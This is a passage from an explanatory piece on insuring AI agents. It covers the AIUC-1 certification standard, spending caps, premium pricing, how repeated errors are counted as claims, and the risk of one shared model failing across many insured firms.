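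A buyer needs to check whose losses a policy covers. Liability insurance pays when the insured firm owes money to someone else. If the invoice agent sends $600,000 of the manufacturer's own money to a forger, nobody has a claim against the manufacturer, so a pure liability policy would pay nothing.

Armilla advertises "high aggregate limits" for its policies. An aggregate limit is the most an insurer will pay for all claims in the policy period, so the customer bears any losses above it.

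### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, links insurance to a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. AIUC explains how certification works in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the agent's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and then decides whether to issue a certificate. The standard also calls for outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent can take unauthorised actions through its tools. BSI, the British standards body, now offers certification too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

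The July 2026 version of the standard lists "rate limits and transaction caps" among the controls a firm should have, and human approval for sensitive actions as one a firm may add. The standard therefore gives automatic limits priority over approval, but it doesn't specify how high the limits should be.

This control also omits a cumulative limit. A rate limit and a transaction cap together restrict total spending, but often too loosely. If the manufacturer's agent may make 150 payments a day of up to $10,000 each, it can spend $1.5 million a day, five times the manufacturer's cumulative limit.

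A certificate for the vendor's agent also gives little information about how the manufacturer has set it up. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that such certificates don't prove a particular use is properly configured, and don't relieve the user of responsibility. It recommended that firms reassess an agent after certain changes, including to its spending authority or approval thresholds.

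The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, sees a conflict of interest in AIUC writing the standard, running the tests, issuing the certificates and selling the insurance. The vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a fair answer, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

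### Whether premiums reflect limits

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC ties the price and availability of insurance to audit results. AIUC's co-founder told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass "could get better terms", much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. Neither statement gives a figure, so it is unclear whether a firm with a hard cap pays less than one without. Even a known discount for certified agents wouldn't show how much of it was due to the cap, because the certificate covers more than fifty controls.

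The manufacturer could find out by asking an insurer for two quotes on its refund agent, one with the $1,000 per-transaction limit and one without. On the earlier figures, the limit cuts the expected loss by $49,000 a year, so the premium should fall by roughly that much if the policy covered every wrong refund in full. With a $25,000 deductible (the part of each claim that the manufacturer pays itself), the insurer would never pay for a $200 error, and the limit would save the insurer about $25,000 a year on the one $50,000 error.

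A repeated fault is harder to price because the parties may disagree about how many claims it produces. Suppose the policy has the same $25,000 deductible and pays up to $1 million per claim, and the agent makes 5,000 wrong refunds of $1,000. The insurer pays $1 million if the refunds count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 5,000, because each is below the deductible. Policies often contain clauses that combine related claims, but Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, warn that it could be hard to decide whether such a clause applies when an AI tool repeats an error.

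### Whether insurers will enforce good limits

Observer argues that insurance will push firms towards better controls, as it did with multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. According to the article, insurers made this a condition of cyber insurance, and firms that wanted to stay insured adopted it. The article gives no data on how much of the change insurers caused. There are some signs that AI insurance is developing in the same way as cyber insurance. The law firm Fenwick notes that older policies didn't mention cyberattacks and so covered them by default, until insurers added exclusions and then sold separate cover.

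Multi-factor login is easier for an insurer to require than a good spending limit, because the insurer can simply ask whether every employee uses it. A firm could truthfully say it has a spending cap even if the cap is far too high, rises automatically or covers only one of the agent's accounts. To judge the cap, the insurer would need to know what the agent normally spends and test whether a payment that would exceed the cap fails.

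The more serious objection is that one fault could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It would pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it would pay about 18 claims, or $18 million, in a one-in-a-hundred bad year. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and fail together once a century on average, the yearly average is still $10 million, but the bad year costs $1 billion. Past claims would give little warning, since there is an 82% chance of no claims in twenty years.

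Certification may not solve this. AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If a test misses a fault in one agent, it will probably miss the same fault in every other agent that runs on the same model.

Cumulative limits would make a shared fault easier to insure. If each of the 1,000 firms had a limit that kept its loss to $60,000, the worst case would be a total loss of $60 million, and the insurer could set aside enough money without predicting how often models fail. This is a good reason for insurers to demand such limits for payments. This approach wouldn't work for promises or deleted records, which have no comparable maximum loss.

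But an insurer can protect itself just as well by capping its payout at $60,000 per customer and leaving the customer to bear the rest. It may prefer to do that or to exclude AI altogether, because checking 1,000 firms' limits costs money. Insurers will therefore probably require firms to have limits well before they can tell whether those limits work.

Better records would help insurers judge the risk. Banks have pooled anonymous reports of their operational losses since 2002, and Observer says the database holds more than a million events. There is no agreed definition of an AI agent incident yet. AIUC has proposed one, along with measures an insurer could use to estimate a shared loss, such as the most an agent can spend, how fast it can spend it, how long the firm would take to notice a fault, and how many other firms use the same model.
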